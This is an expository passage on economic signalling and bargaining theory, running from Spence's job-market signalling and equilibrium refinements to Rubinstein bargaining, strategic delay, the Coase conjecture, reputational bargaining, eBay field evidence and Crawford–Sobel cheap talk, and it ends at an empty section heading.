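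The receiver also has to notice the signal and know roughly what it would cost to fake. A firm earns nothing from a certificate that customers don't read, and customers who are wrong about k_L will require the wrong number of audits. If a consultant found a way to get unreliable firms through an audit for 1,250 dollars instead of 2,500, the minimum for a credible signal would rise from two audits to four, and customers who still accepted two would pay the full price for bad service. AI writing tools can lower k_L for written signals. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that the extra signalling then needed can cost more than the tools save.

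### The single-crossing condition

The single-crossing condition requires that sending more of a signal costs one type less than another. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, express it through trades. If a weaker type would accept sending more of the signal in return for a better price, a stronger type must strictly prefer to do so. Suppose customers offer the haulage firms 1,500 dollars more for each extra audit. A reliable firm accepts because an audit costs it 1,000 dollars, and an unreliable firm refuses because an audit costs it 2,500. The name comes from a graph of price against the number of audits. A line joining the combinations that a firm finds equally good rises by 1,000 dollars per audit for the reliable firm and 2,500 for the unreliable firm, so two such lines, one for each firm, can cross only once.

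When the condition holds, a stronger type never sends less of the signal than a weaker type in any equilibrium. Different types may still send the same amount, but a receiver never has reason to treat more of the signal as evidence of a weaker type. Kreps and Sobel mention that the condition isn't a natural assumption in litigation, so settlement offers may not support this inference.

### The cheapest separation, and what it wastes

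Spence's range contains infinitely many equilibria, and they all give the employer the same information. A requirement of 1.9 units identifies the productive applicants no better than one of 1.1, but costs each of them 0.4 more. The equilibrium with the least signalling that still separates the types is often called the Riley outcome, after the economist John Riley, who singled it out in 1979. With two types, the signal in this equilibrium is D/k_L, the lowest level at which the weaker type gains nothing by imitating the stronger. The stronger type then spends D·k_H/k_L, which is 0.5 in Spence's example and 2,000 dollars for the reliable haulage firm.

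Kreps and Sobel describe how to build a separating equilibrium for any number of types. The weakest type sends only the signal it would send anyway, and each type above it signals just enough to deter the type below from copying it. Add a third group to Spence's example that produces 3 and pays 1/3 for a unit of education. The group that produces 2 still buys one unit and is left with 1.5. To deter that group, the new one must buy y units such that 3 − y/2 is no more than 1.5, so it buys three. After paying for their education, the groups have 1, 1.5 and 2. If the groups are equally large and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, which is 2. Signaling therefore leaves the top group no better off and the other two worse off.

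Nobody here is making a mistake, because an individual in the top group who skipped the education would be paid less. In Spence's example with two groups of equal size, signaling also leaves both groups worse off. Without signals, everybody gets 1.5. With them, the low group gets 1 and the high group gets 2 − y*/2, which is below 1.5 whenever y* is above 1. The high group can gain from signaling only if it is a minority. For example, if 80% of applicants produce 1, the wage without signals is 1.2, while a high-productivity applicant who buys slightly more than one unit of education is left with nearly 1.5.

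These losses arise partly because the employer in the example can't do anything useful with the information. Spence accepts that sorting people into the right jobs is valuable in itself, and in a negotiation, being able to tell the types apart can determine whether there is a deal at all. Suppose only one haulage firm in five is reliable, and that such a firm spends 17,000 dollars on a year's deliveries. Customers who can't tell the firms apart will pay only 16,000, so the reliable ones leave the market. If the reliable firms can identify themselves by spending 2,000 on two audits, they earn 20,000, spend 19,000 in total and stay. The audits use up 2,000 of the 3,000 dollars of surplus from each of these deals, but without them the whole surplus would be lost.

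There are also pooling equilibria, in which the signal carries no information. In one, nobody gets education, because the employer pays 2 only to applicants with y* units and has set y* so high that even productive applicants prefer the average wage. In another, everybody gets it. If the employer assumes that people without y* units produce 1, and pays the average to those who have them, both groups will get y* units as long as y* is less than the proportion of high-productivity applicants. Suppose four haulage firms in five are reliable and every firm passes one audit. Customers pay 19,000 dollars to each certified firm and would pay 15,000 to any firm without a certificate. The audit costs an unreliable firm 2,500, but dropping it would reduce the firm's income by 4,000, so the firm keeps its certificate. Customers can't use the certificate to tell which firms are reliable, yet any firm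 would be worse off without one. Spence notes that this can happen even when the signal costs both groups the same. The fact that everybody meets a requirement therefore doesn't prove that the signal works. Checking that requires comparing people who have the signal with some who don't.

Two groups that differ only in appearance can also face different requirements. In Spence's example, an employer expects 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Both figures are inside the range, so both beliefs are self-confirming, and productive women need more education than productive men to prove the same thing. Any gap in pay or schooling comes from employers' equilibrium beliefs, though an outsider might attribute it to the women themselves.

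### Imitation has to be expensive, honesty doesn't

A signal can be credible even when the honest sender pays little for it, although the theory's usual name, "costly signalling", has led many people to think that credibility comes from the honest sender paying a lot. In the Riley outcome, the honest sender pays D·k_H/k_L, which approaches zero as imitation becomes more expensive relative to honesty. If an audit cost a reliable firm 10 dollars and an unreliable one 5,000, a single audit would separate them, and the reliable firm would pay 10 dollars for a price rise of 5,000.

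Biologists have argued about this for decades. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a wasteful handicap that only a fit bird can bear. Alan Grafen's mathematical model of 1990 persuaded most of the field. In that model a male's chance of survival is his quality raised to the power of his signal. At a signal strength of 2, a male of quality 0.9 has an 81% chance of survival and a male of quality 0.5 has a 25% chance. The same display therefore reduces the weaker male's chance of survival much more, which is the single-crossing idea again. But with this formula any display reduces every male's chance of survival, and Grafen took this as support for Zahavi's claim that honest signals have to be costly.

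Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that the conclusion depends on the formula. They imagine a signal that is free up to the animal's true quality and lethal beyond it, so every animal signals its exact quality at no cost. This case is deliberately extreme, but smooth cost curves can give nearly the same result. Honesty requires that, at the honest signal, a slight exaggeration adds at least as much to the animal's costs as to its benefits. This condition limits how shallow the cost curve can be at that point, but does not determine the signal's total cost. A curve that stays almost flat and then rises sharply can therefore keep signals honest at very little cost.

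Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) extended this result in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They derive a general formula in which the cost to an honest sender has no effect on whether honesty is stable. This cost can even be negative, meaning that the signal would be worth sending even if nobody saw it, as when a haulage firm saves money by keeping its records in order. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment with human participants that tested the two accounts against each other and supported the trade-off account.

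Researchers still disagree about how much of Zahavi's idea to keep. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, want to abandon it altogether. They argue that Grafen misread his own model and that there is no evidence that costlier animal signals are more reliable. Chisausky and colleagues agree that honest signals don't have to be costly in general, but point out that some could still work as Zahavi described, with honest senders bearing a substantial cost. Finding out which signals do requires fieldwork. Their view seems the better one, but the disagreement hardly matters for testing a signal, since both sides accept that the cost of faking a signal is what keeps it honest.

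That cost doesn't have to come from producing the signal. The black bib on a male sparrow's throat shows how well he fights, and it costs almost nothing to grow. Other sparrows can check it by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. Paper wasps likewise attack weak individuals that have the facial markings of strong ones. A peahen can't check a peacock's genes this way, because their quality shows only later, in his chicks. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that animals will use low-cost signals where receivers can verify them or where the two sides want the same thing, and costly ones elsewhere.

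They add two points that apply to negotiation. When honesty depends on punishment, an honest sender can be punished over a misunderstanding, so the signal has to be precise. And a signal that is credible because it is costly to produce tends to lose its credibility over time, because senders keep looking for cheaper ways to make it. Punishments stay effective longer, since the receivers control them and have no reason to weaken them. A deposit that a liar forfeits works like the sparrows' attacks.

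### Why so many equilibria survive

In Spence's example, an employer can keep requiring 1.9 units of education even though 1.1 would be enough, because he believes that an applicant with 1.5 units would produce only 1. He is wrong, but he never finds out because nobody applies with 1.5 units. This is an off-path belief, so Bayes' rule does not restrict it.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out empty threats, but not threats that rest on a belief. In the general recipe that Kreps and Sobel describe, the receiver assumes that any unexpected signal comes from the worst type and responds harshly. This response is sensible given that belief, and it stops senders from trying a different signal. Theorists have therefore looked for further conditions, called refinements, that exclude unreasonable beliefs.

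*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) introduced the best-known test, the intuitive criterion. It applies to a signal that no type sends in a given equilibrium. The criterion rules out every type that would do worse by sending the signal than it does in the equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the response best for that type. The receiver should assume that the signal comes from one of the remaining types. If one of those types would then be sure to gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails the test.

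The criterion rules out the equilibrium with a requirement of 1.9 units. A low-productivity applicant who bought 1.5 units would have at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 he gets now, so the employer should conclude that anyone with 1.5 units produces 2. A high-productivity applicant can then buy 1.5 units instead of 1.9 and save the cost of the rest. The same argument rules out every requirement above 1, which leaves only the Riley outcome. It also rules out the equilibrium in which nobody buys education. With groups of equal size, everyone in that equilibrium gets 1.5. An applicant who bought 0.75 units would have at most 1.25 if his productivity were low and 1.625 if it were high, so only a high-productivity applicant could want to buy that amount.

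### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps illustrated the criterion with a game in which a stranger orders beer or quiche for breakfast. He is surly with probability 90% and a wimp with probability 10%. A second man sees the order and decides whether to challenge him to a duel, which he wants to do only if the stranger is more likely than not a wimp. The stranger gets 1 point for having his favourite breakfast (beer if he is surly, quiche if he is a wimp) and 2 points for avoiding the duel.

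| Stranger's type | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wimp | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

By the test above, beer can't separate the types, because a wimp who orders it gives up 1 point but gains 2 if the other man takes him for surly. So the two pure-strategy equilibria are both pooling. In the first, both types order beer and nobody fights, because the chance that a beer drinker is a wimp is only 10%. The second man would challenge anyone who ordered quiche. In the second, both types order quiche and nobody fights. The second man would take anyone who ordered beer for a wimp and challenge him.

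The criterion rules out that last belief. In the quiche equilibrium the wimp already has 3 points, the most he can get. Beer would give him 2 at best, so the criterion excludes him as a possible beer drinker. A surly stranger has 2 points and could get 3 by ordering beer. The second man should therefore take a beer drinker to be surly and leave him alone. A surly stranger who knows this orders beer, so the equilibrium fails.

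The beer equilibrium passes the criterion. In this equilibrium the surly type already gets his highest payoff, so anyone who orders quiche must be a wimp, and the second man is right to challenge him. The criterion has picked out one equilibrium, but the second man still learns nothing about the stranger's type from his breakfast. A refinement helps predict which convention people will follow, but that convention may be uninformative.

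The intuitive criterion rules out no type when every type could conceivably gain from an unexpected signal. A stricter condition called D1 compares how readily each type would send it. Fudenberg and He (2017) give a small example in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*. The sender is equally likely to be a high or low type, and can either stay out and get 0 or come in and let the receiver accept or reject. Acceptance gives the high type 2 and the low type 1, while rejection gives them −2 and −3 respectively. The receiver wants to accept if the chance of a high type is above one third.

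In one equilibrium, both types stay out because the receiver would take anyone who entered for a low type. This equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, since either type would enter if it were sure of acceptance. But a high type would enter if it expected a chance of acceptance above 1/2, while a low type would need more than 3/4, so any chance that tempts the low type also tempts the high type. Under D1, the receiver therefore puts no weight on the low type and accepts, and the equilibrium fails. In games like Spence's with three or more types, a condition as strong as D1 is generally needed to single out the Riley outcome.

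### Are these refinements any good?

Refinements of this kind select the Riley outcome, which doesn't depend on how many weak types there are, as long as there are some. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing part of the theory. If 1% of applicants in Spence's example produce 1 and the rest produce 2, the wage without signals is 1.99. In the Riley outcome, the stronger 99% each spend 0.5 to distinguish themselves and are left with 1.5. If there were no weak applicants, nobody would signal. It is hard to believe that a market would waste about a quarter of its output to identify 1% of applicants.

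The criterion also relies on payoffs from the equilibrium it is used to reject. In the earlier case where nobody buys education, everyone gets 1.5. By the criterion, only a productive applicant would buy 0.75 units, because an unproductive one would get 1.25 instead of 1.5. But if productive applicants start buying it, the employer will soon realise that the applicants without education are unproductive and pay them 1. They will then prefer 1.25 and buy 0.75 units too, so the purchase will no longer show that an applicant is productive.

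George Mailath and his co-authors proposed an alternative in 1993. A receiver who sees an unexpected signal should check whether some types send it in another equilibrium and prefer the result there. If so, he should interpret the signal as an attempt to move to that equilibrium. An equilibrium that withstands all such attempts is called undefeated. When weak types are rare, this approach favours pooling, which fits common sense better. In Spence's example, the productive applicants prefer pooling without education to the Riley outcome whenever they are in the majority.

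Experiments give the intuitive criterion limited support. In 1992 Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt reported laboratory versions of the beer-quiche game. In their basic version, play mostly moved to the equilibrium that passes the criterion, but with other payoffs it moved towards the one that fails. They traced the difference to the early rounds, when subjects were still working out how to play and receivers were learning which type tended to send which message. If receivers learned the "wrong" association then, it could persist. In 1994 Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter published a wider test, using a series of games that each had one equilibrium more refined than another. Subjects tended towards the more refined equilibrium when the refinement was fairly simple, but less so as the refinements became subtler.

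These results suggest that people learn what an unusual signal means by seeing who sends it, rather than by reasoning from first principles. Fudenberg and He base their defence of refinements on the same idea. In their model, people don't know how others will respond to a signal, so they sometimes send one to find out. Different types have different reasons to experiment, which gives receivers some evidence about signals that are never sent in equilibrium.

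In their small example, a high type, a low type and a receiver play the game repeatedly, and both senders start out thinking that rejection is slightly more likely than acceptance. If they care only about today's payoff, both stay out and learn nothing, so they stay out for ever and the unreasonable equilibrium lasts. A patient sender has a reason to come in anyway, because if it discovers that the receiver accepts, it can gain in every later round. The high type gets 1 more than the low type from coming in, whatever the receiver does, so it never gives up sooner. The receiver therefore sees high types come in at least as often as low ones. Eventually he puts the chance of a high type above one third and starts to accept. With one set of starting beliefs, this happens once the players value a payoff in the next round at 92% or more of the same payoff today.

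Fudenberg and He prove a general version for large populations in which newcomers replace those who leave. In the beer-quiche game, patient surly types try beer at least as often as wimps do. Experienced receivers then have no reason to treat a beer drinker as a likely wimp, so the equilibrium in which everybody eats quiche can't last.

The defence requires that senders are patient and expect to play many times, and that receivers have enough experience to have seen rare signals and found out who sent them. Used-car dealers who bargain every week may meet those conditions, but a family selling its only van doesn't and will have to guess what an unusual message means.

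## Delay and firmness as signals

A haulage firm can pay for audits, but someone haggling over a van seldom has such evidence to show. He can refuse an offer, take a long time to reply, or name the same price again. If he wants the van, each of these delays the deal or risks losing it, so any of them might work as a costly signal. To see what they reveal, it helps to know how the parties would bargain if neither had private information.

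### Taking turns with nothing hidden

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. There is no last round. In the best-known version, the players want to settle because a gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same gain now. A patient player has a high δ.

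Let x be the share the seller keeps when she proposes and y the share the buyer keeps when he does. She offers him just enough to make refusing pointless, so 1 − x = δ_B·y. He treats her the same way, so 1 − y = δ_S·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_S·δ_B).

In the van example, the seller will take no less than 4,000 dollars, the buyer will pay no more than 10,000, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. The seller asks 7,158, which gives her 52.6% of the 6,000 surplus. The buyer accepts at once, because although he could refuse and get the van for 6,842 in the next round, that gain of 3,158 would be worth only 2,842 to him today, the same as he gets by accepting. If his discount factor were 0.95 and hers stayed at 0.9, he would pay only 6,069, again without waiting, because she knows that he is more patient. If the rounds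 are very short, it hardly matters who makes the first offer, and two equally patient parties settle close to 7,000, the price that Nash's solution gives.

Rubinstein also considered players who bear a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting. If the first proposer has the lower cost, they take the whole pie, however small the difference. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer‐Kodritsch, 2018) shows that the equilibrium is still unique and efficient, with immediate agreement, when people give extra weight to the present, so this bias alone doesn't explain why negotiations drag on.

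Hidden types can explain delay. If the seller doesn't know whether the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 or 0.95, an impatient buyer would like to pass for a patient one and save about 1,100 dollars. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, analysed this situation with two possible types of opponent. Within the class of equilibria he considered, there is typically only one, and it depends on the uninformed player's initial beliefs.

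### Waiting as proof of a low limit

Now suppose that only the buyer knows his value. The seller would get $8,000 from a buyer whose value she knew to be $10,000, and $5,000 from one whose value she believed to be $6,000. The high-value buyer therefore gains $2,000 if she recognises him and $5,000 if she mistakes him for a low-value buyer. If she believes that only a low-value buyer would hold out for n rounds, the high-value buyer has to choose between gaining $2,000 now and $5,000 after n rounds.

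| Rounds of waiting | High-value buyer's gain from paying 5,000, in today's terms | Low-value buyer's gain from paying 5,000, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 3,281 | 656 |
| 8 | 2,152 | 430 |
| 9 | 1,937 | 387 |

Waiting is convincing only once it has shrunk the gain from 5,000 dollars to 2,000, or 40%. At a discount factor of 0.9, that takes nine rounds. A low-value buyer will wait that long because he otherwise gets nothing. But by then the delay has destroyed 61% of the 2,000-dollar surplus in his deal, and the seller bears half of that loss although she has nothing to prove.

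In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1992) shows that delay satisfies the single-crossing condition. A buyer with value B and discount rate r will wait only if the price p falls by at least r(B − p) per unit of time. At a price of 5,000, the high-value buyer therefore needs a price cut five times as large as the low-value buyer does. In Cramton's model, buyers and sellers signal by waiting rather than by naming tough prices, because a tough price is easier to imitate.

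In his model, the buyer and seller each have a hidden value that can fall anywhere in a range. At first both stay silent, and each grows more pessimistic, since a partner with a lot to gain would have spoken by now. Eventually the one with more to gain makes an offer, which reveals that party's value. If the seller makes this offer, the buyer either accepts it or waits to prove that his value is low, then makes a counter-offer that she accepts at once. In this equilibrium, every worthwhile deal eventually goes through. Hidden information still wastes surplus, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem requires, but the waste takes the form of delay.

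The length of the buyer's wait has a neat formula when offers can follow each other quickly. The parties then split the surplus evenly, given what the seller believes. If the buyer waits a little longer, he loses interest on his half. In return she lowers her estimate of the surplus, and half of that reduction goes to him through the price. The two effects balance if her estimate falls at the rate r, so after a wait of t

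e^(−rt) = (buyer's surplus) / (surplus of the buyer who would only just have accepted at once).

If the van is worth 10,000 to that marginal buyer and the seller would accept 4,000, a buyer who values it at 7,000 has half as much surplus and must wait until his gain has lost half its value. At ordinary interest of 10% a year, this would take about seven years. Negotiations over a van don't last that long, so waiting can signal something only if the loss from waiting is much greater than interest. It may be for a courier who can't work without a van, or for a firm whose staff are on strike. How patient an AI agent is depends on its principal's instructions. Cramton also warns that his equilibrium is only one of a continuum, so it shows how rational people might use delay but doesn't predict that they will.

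Shortening the rounds doesn't shorten the wait. If each round in the nine-round example took half as long, the buyer would have to wait about 18 rounds. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Admati and Perry showed that when the parties choose how long to take over each offer, the delay remains even if the minimum time between offers becomes very small. Cramton, whose model builds on theirs, points out the important assumption that a party can't change an offer until the other side responds, so the buyer's silence holds up the sale. If the seller can lower her price while he is still thinking, the result is very different.

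### A seller who can always lower her price

The seller in the earlier example would accept 4,000 dollars and thinks the buyer is equally likely to value the item at 10,000 or 6,000. If she can make only one offer, she asks 10,000 and gains 3,000 on average. If she can instead make a new offer each round, with a discount factor of 0.9, she will lower her price to 6,000 after a refusal that she thinks came from a low-value buyer. A high-value buyer can foresee this. Waiting would gain him 4,000 next round, which is worth 3,600 now, so he refuses any first price above 6,400. Her best plan is to ask 6,400 and then 6,000, for an average gain of 2,100. If the rounds are ten times shorter, her first price falls to about 6,040 and her average gain to about 2,010, close to the 2,000 she would gain by asking 6,000 at the start.

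The van seller therefore loses nearly all the benefit of charging high-value buyers more when she can make more offers. Ronald Coase predicted this for a monopolist who sells a durable good to many buyers, which is mathematically the same problem as one seller facing one buyer of unknown value. As Gul (2008) recounts in *Faruk Gul on Hugo F. Sonnenschein*, Coase reasoned that a monopolist who has served the keenest customers will always want to cut the price for the rest, and so ends up selling at the competitive price. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) supplied the game theory in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*. In bargaining terms, according to *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, the uninformed party does as badly as if she were certain to be facing the strongest possible opponent, and there is almost no delay. For the van seller, the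 strongest opponent is the buyer who values the van at 6,000.

The result holds only if the seller cannot commit herself to a price or to walking away, and can make offers in quick succession. It also matters whether there is a gap between her limit and the lowest value a buyer might have. In the example the gap is 2,000 dollars, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson prove that the equilibrium is unique when such a gap exists. Without a gap there can be many equilibria, and Coase's conclusion holds for those in which buyers respond only to the current price. If buyers may also react to earlier prices, for example by treating any price cut as a sign that she will soon cut it much further, she can sometimes keep her price up. Cramton cites work by Ausubel and Deneckere showing that a very wide range of outcomes is then possible.

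McAfee and Wiseman, in *Capacity Choice Counters Coase Conjecture*, add that the conjecture requires a perfectly durable good, so that buyers don't come back for another, and a seller who can serve everyone quickly. If selling faster costs more, for instance because she has to hire more staff, she can credibly sell slowly. She then keeps at least 29.8% of the profit she could have made by committing to a price.

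### A reputation for stubbornness

Everybody knows the seller will lower her price. She would do better if buyers thought she might never do so. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this possibility. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type, who always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. All other parties are flexible but can pretend to be stubborn. The hidden type here describes how a party bargains, whereas in the models above it described what the party wanted or how long it could wait.

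Suppose the first party demands a share α₁ and the second α₂, and the two demands total more than the whole pie. A flexible party who asks for less reveals that it is flexible. If offers can be frequent, it then gives in almost immediately, for the same reason that Coase's seller does. Each party can therefore only hold out or concede, so the negotiation becomes a war of attrition. Cramton begins his paper with a newspaper report of a similar standoff in 1969, when an American and a North Korean general sat opposite each other at Panmunjom for four and a half hours without speaking, while the American waited for the other to propose a recess.

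In equilibrium a flexible party must be indifferent between conceding now and holding out a little longer. If the second party concedes, it gets 1 − α₁, so waiting costs it interest of r₂(1 − α₁) per year. If the first party gives in instead, the second gets α₂, which is α₁ + α₂ − 1 more. The first party must therefore concede at a yearly rate of

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1),

and λ₂ is the same expression with the parties swapped.

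Suppose each party demands 60%, interest is 10% a year, and the chance of being stubborn is 10% for the first party and 1% for the second. Both concession rates are then 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 0.2 a year. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. The first party's probability rises from 10% to 27% after five years and reaches 100% after 11.5, while the second party's, starting from 1%, would take 23 years to reach 100%. But both probabilities must reach 100% at the same time. If the first party were known to be stubborn while the second was still in doubt, a flexible second party would concede immediately, so a flexible first party would have stopped conceding shortly before to wait for that concession.

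To close the gap in reputation, the second party must concede immediately with probability 0.9. If it doesn't concede, Bayes' rule raises its probability of being stubborn from 1% to 0.01/0.1 = 10%, the same as the first party's. After that, the parties concede at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so half of the remaining disputes end within about 21 months. A flexible first party expects 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the pie, and a flexible second party expects 40%. A nine-percentage-point difference in reputation therefore settles most disputes immediately in the first party's favour, although both parties are very probably bluffing.

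If both had started at 10%, neither would have conceded immediately. Each flexible party would then expect only 40% of the pie, the same share it could have got by conceding on the first day, and the standoff would use up the remaining 20%.

A party can do better by demanding less. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and the first demands 50% while the second still demands 60%. The first party's reputation grows faster than the second's, and the second gives way at once with probability 0.6. The first party expects 46%, compared with 40% if it had also demanded 60%. As the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, this advantage becomes decisive. Abreu and Gul prove that in this limit, if there are enough different stubborn types to imitate, delay disappears and the parties' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. Rubinstein's model gives the same shares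 when the rounds are short, but Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on who proposes when, provided that both parties can make offers often.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the theory in a laboratory where subjects might unknowingly be playing a computer that never conceded. The subjects copied the computers' demands, as the theory predicts, and bargaining involved costly delays. But some subjects opened with modest demands that gave the other side what it wanted.

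### What happens on eBay

The largest test of these ideas comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer respond to a listed price with an offer. In the data, each side could make up to three offers, each open for 48 hours. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed 88 million listings from 2012 and 2013, of which 25 million led to bargaining. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, declined 40% and countered 27%. Altogether, 45% of the negotiations ended in a deal.

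Rubinstein's model, in which nothing is hidden, predicts the immediate deals but can't produce the failures or the late agreements. Models with hidden types can, as can models in which the parties start from different priors, or the one in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025), where a bargainer who has lost track of time refuses a last offer just before the deadline. The failures waste a good deal of surplus. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product on eBay, 43% of negotiations break down even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

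Buyers who chose slower shipping, and so were presumably more patient, paid lower prices, as the theory predicts. Sellers' offers tended to fall and buyers' offers to rise as the talks went on, which fits the idea that high-value buyers and low-cost sellers settle first. On cheap items, buyers more often paid the listed price and sellers more often accepted the first offer. Backus and colleagues take this as evidence that each round has a fixed cost, as in the other version of Rubinstein's model.

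None of this shows that people read delay as a signal, because a slow reply may come from a seller with an unusual item, and the item may be what puts the buyer off. To separate the two, Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, looked at how long the same person had taken in their previous negotiation, with someone else and over a different item. People who have been slow lately, perhaps because they are spending less time online, tend to stay slow for a while. The part of a delay that carries over from the previous negotiation has nothing to do with the present item, so its effects should be those of delay itself.

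Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make their first counter-offer. Doubling that delay made the buyer 6% less likely to counter and 3% more likely to decline, and it cut the chance of a sale by 4%. If the item sold, the price was about 74 cents higher. Doubling a buyer's delay made the seller about 4% less likely to counter and 5% more likely to accept. These effects are small but fit Cramton's model, in which a slow party has little to gain from a deal and isn't worth pressing. The slowest sellers had also listed their items at high prices compared with similar goods, and the slowest buyers had opened with low offers. A long delay mattered less if the other side had sent its offer between midnight and 5 a.m., when sleep would explain the delay.

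Other results don't fit. A buyer's delay had no detectable effect on the final price, although the buyer in the nine-round example waits only to get a lower price. In Cramton's equilibrium, bargaining ends after at most two offers, but 13.7% of successful negotiations took three or more. Interest over 48 hours is negligible, so something else must discourage waiting, perhaps a private deadline or the risk of losing the item. Fong and Waisman acknowledge that they can't tell whether delay signals a low valuation, patience or bargaining power more generally, or whether anyone delays on purpose.

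Other evidence is also mixed. In a study of captives ransomed from Barbary pirates in Algiers between 1575 and 1692, longer delays led to lower ransoms, but a 2001 laboratory experiment rejected the signalling explanation. People seem to draw only a weak inference from a slow reply.

Firmness appears to help sellers even less. *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining* (Send and Serena, 2022) examines eBay sellers who answered a buyer's first offer by repeating their listed price. Only 1.3% of counter-offers repeated the listed price, and 9.6% of those negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 32.3% of the rest. When insistent sellers did sell, their prices were not significantly higher. Having insisted before was the best predictor of insistence, so some sellers do resemble Abreu and Gul's stubborn types, but there is little sign that flexible sellers copy them. Experienced sellers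 insisted less often than novices. The comparison is only a correlation, since sellers may insist because the lowest price they would accept is high. It also leaves out the many sellers who held to their price by declining without a counter-offer.

These theories don't explain the most common bargaining habits on eBay. The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) lists three: people concede gradually and in return for concessions, they often give up only after several rounds, and they like to split the difference between the last two offers. (Sellers also seem to signal with round-number prices, which cost nothing to choose.) Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, report that an offer exactly halfway between the last two is more likely to succeed than a slightly more generous one. This is hard to explain if sellers simply compare each offer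 with what they could get by waiting. They add that anyone who expects the other side to split the difference ought to open with an extreme figure. Yet Send and Serena found that sellers were especially likely to repeat their listed price when the buyer's first offer was close to zero.

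## Words and documents as signals

A van buyer can also tell the seller that he can't go above 6,000 dollars. This is cheap talk, because he loses nothing by saying it, it binds nobody, and the seller can't check it. An inspection report on the van is hard evidence, which the seller can withhold but can't forge. Cheap talk is sometimes informative, and a negotiator can learn as much from a missing document as from a disclosed one.

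### When a free statement can inform

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm with two jobs and an applicant, Sally, whose ability is equally likely to be high or low. If her ability is high, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. The firm also wants to match the job to her ability, so Sally tells the truth and the firm believes her, since a lie would put her in the wrong job.

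If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally gets 2 from it even when her ability is low, both types claim high ability and the firm learns nothing. She was believable in the first case because it was in her interest for the firm to know her true ability.

Even in the first case, there is an equilibrium in which the firm ignores everything Sally says and she might as well talk nonsense. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that the standard refinements don't help exclude it, because they work from payoffs and the choice of words doesn't directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin still consider babbling absurd in a case like Sally's. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe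 it.

### How much a biased speaker can reveal

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied speakers whose interests partly match the listener's. Suppose a haulage firm can comfortably handle some number of loads a week, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A customer who doesn't know the number wants to assign exactly that many. The firm earns money on every load, so it would like 10 more than it can comfortably handle. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the loads assigned and the number it wants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the firm's bias b is 0.1.

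The customer can't rely on an exact figure. If he took the firm's word, it would add 10 to its true capacity. If he subtracted 10 to allow for this, it would add 20, and so on. But the firm can credibly make a rougher statement. Let it say "small" if its capacity is below a and "large" otherwise. The customer responds with the middle of the range he has heard, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. A firm exactly on the dividing line must be indifferent between the two responses, so the number it wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

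a + b = ½ · [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = a/2 + 1/4, so a = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, or 30 loads. The customer assigns 15 loads to a firm that says "small" and 65 to one that says "large". A firm that can handle 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. A firm that can handle 20 would like to exaggerate a little and get 30, but saying "large" would get it 65. It prefers 15 to 65, so it truthfully says "small".

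Applying the same condition to every dividing line makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. With three messages and a bias of 0.1, the second range would be at least 0.4 long and the third at least 0.8, which don't fit between 0 and 1. So at most two messages can carry information. In general, N messages require 2N(N − 1)b to be less than 1, so three are possible only if b is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At a bias of 1/4, the dividing line falls to zero, and at that bias or any larger one the customer learns nothing from what the firm says.

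Two vague words still help. Without them, the customer would assign 50 loads to every firm, and using them cuts the root-mean-square error from about 29 loads to about 18. Before the firm learns its own capacity, it expects to gain exactly as much from this improvement as the customer does.

### Talk before bargaining over a price

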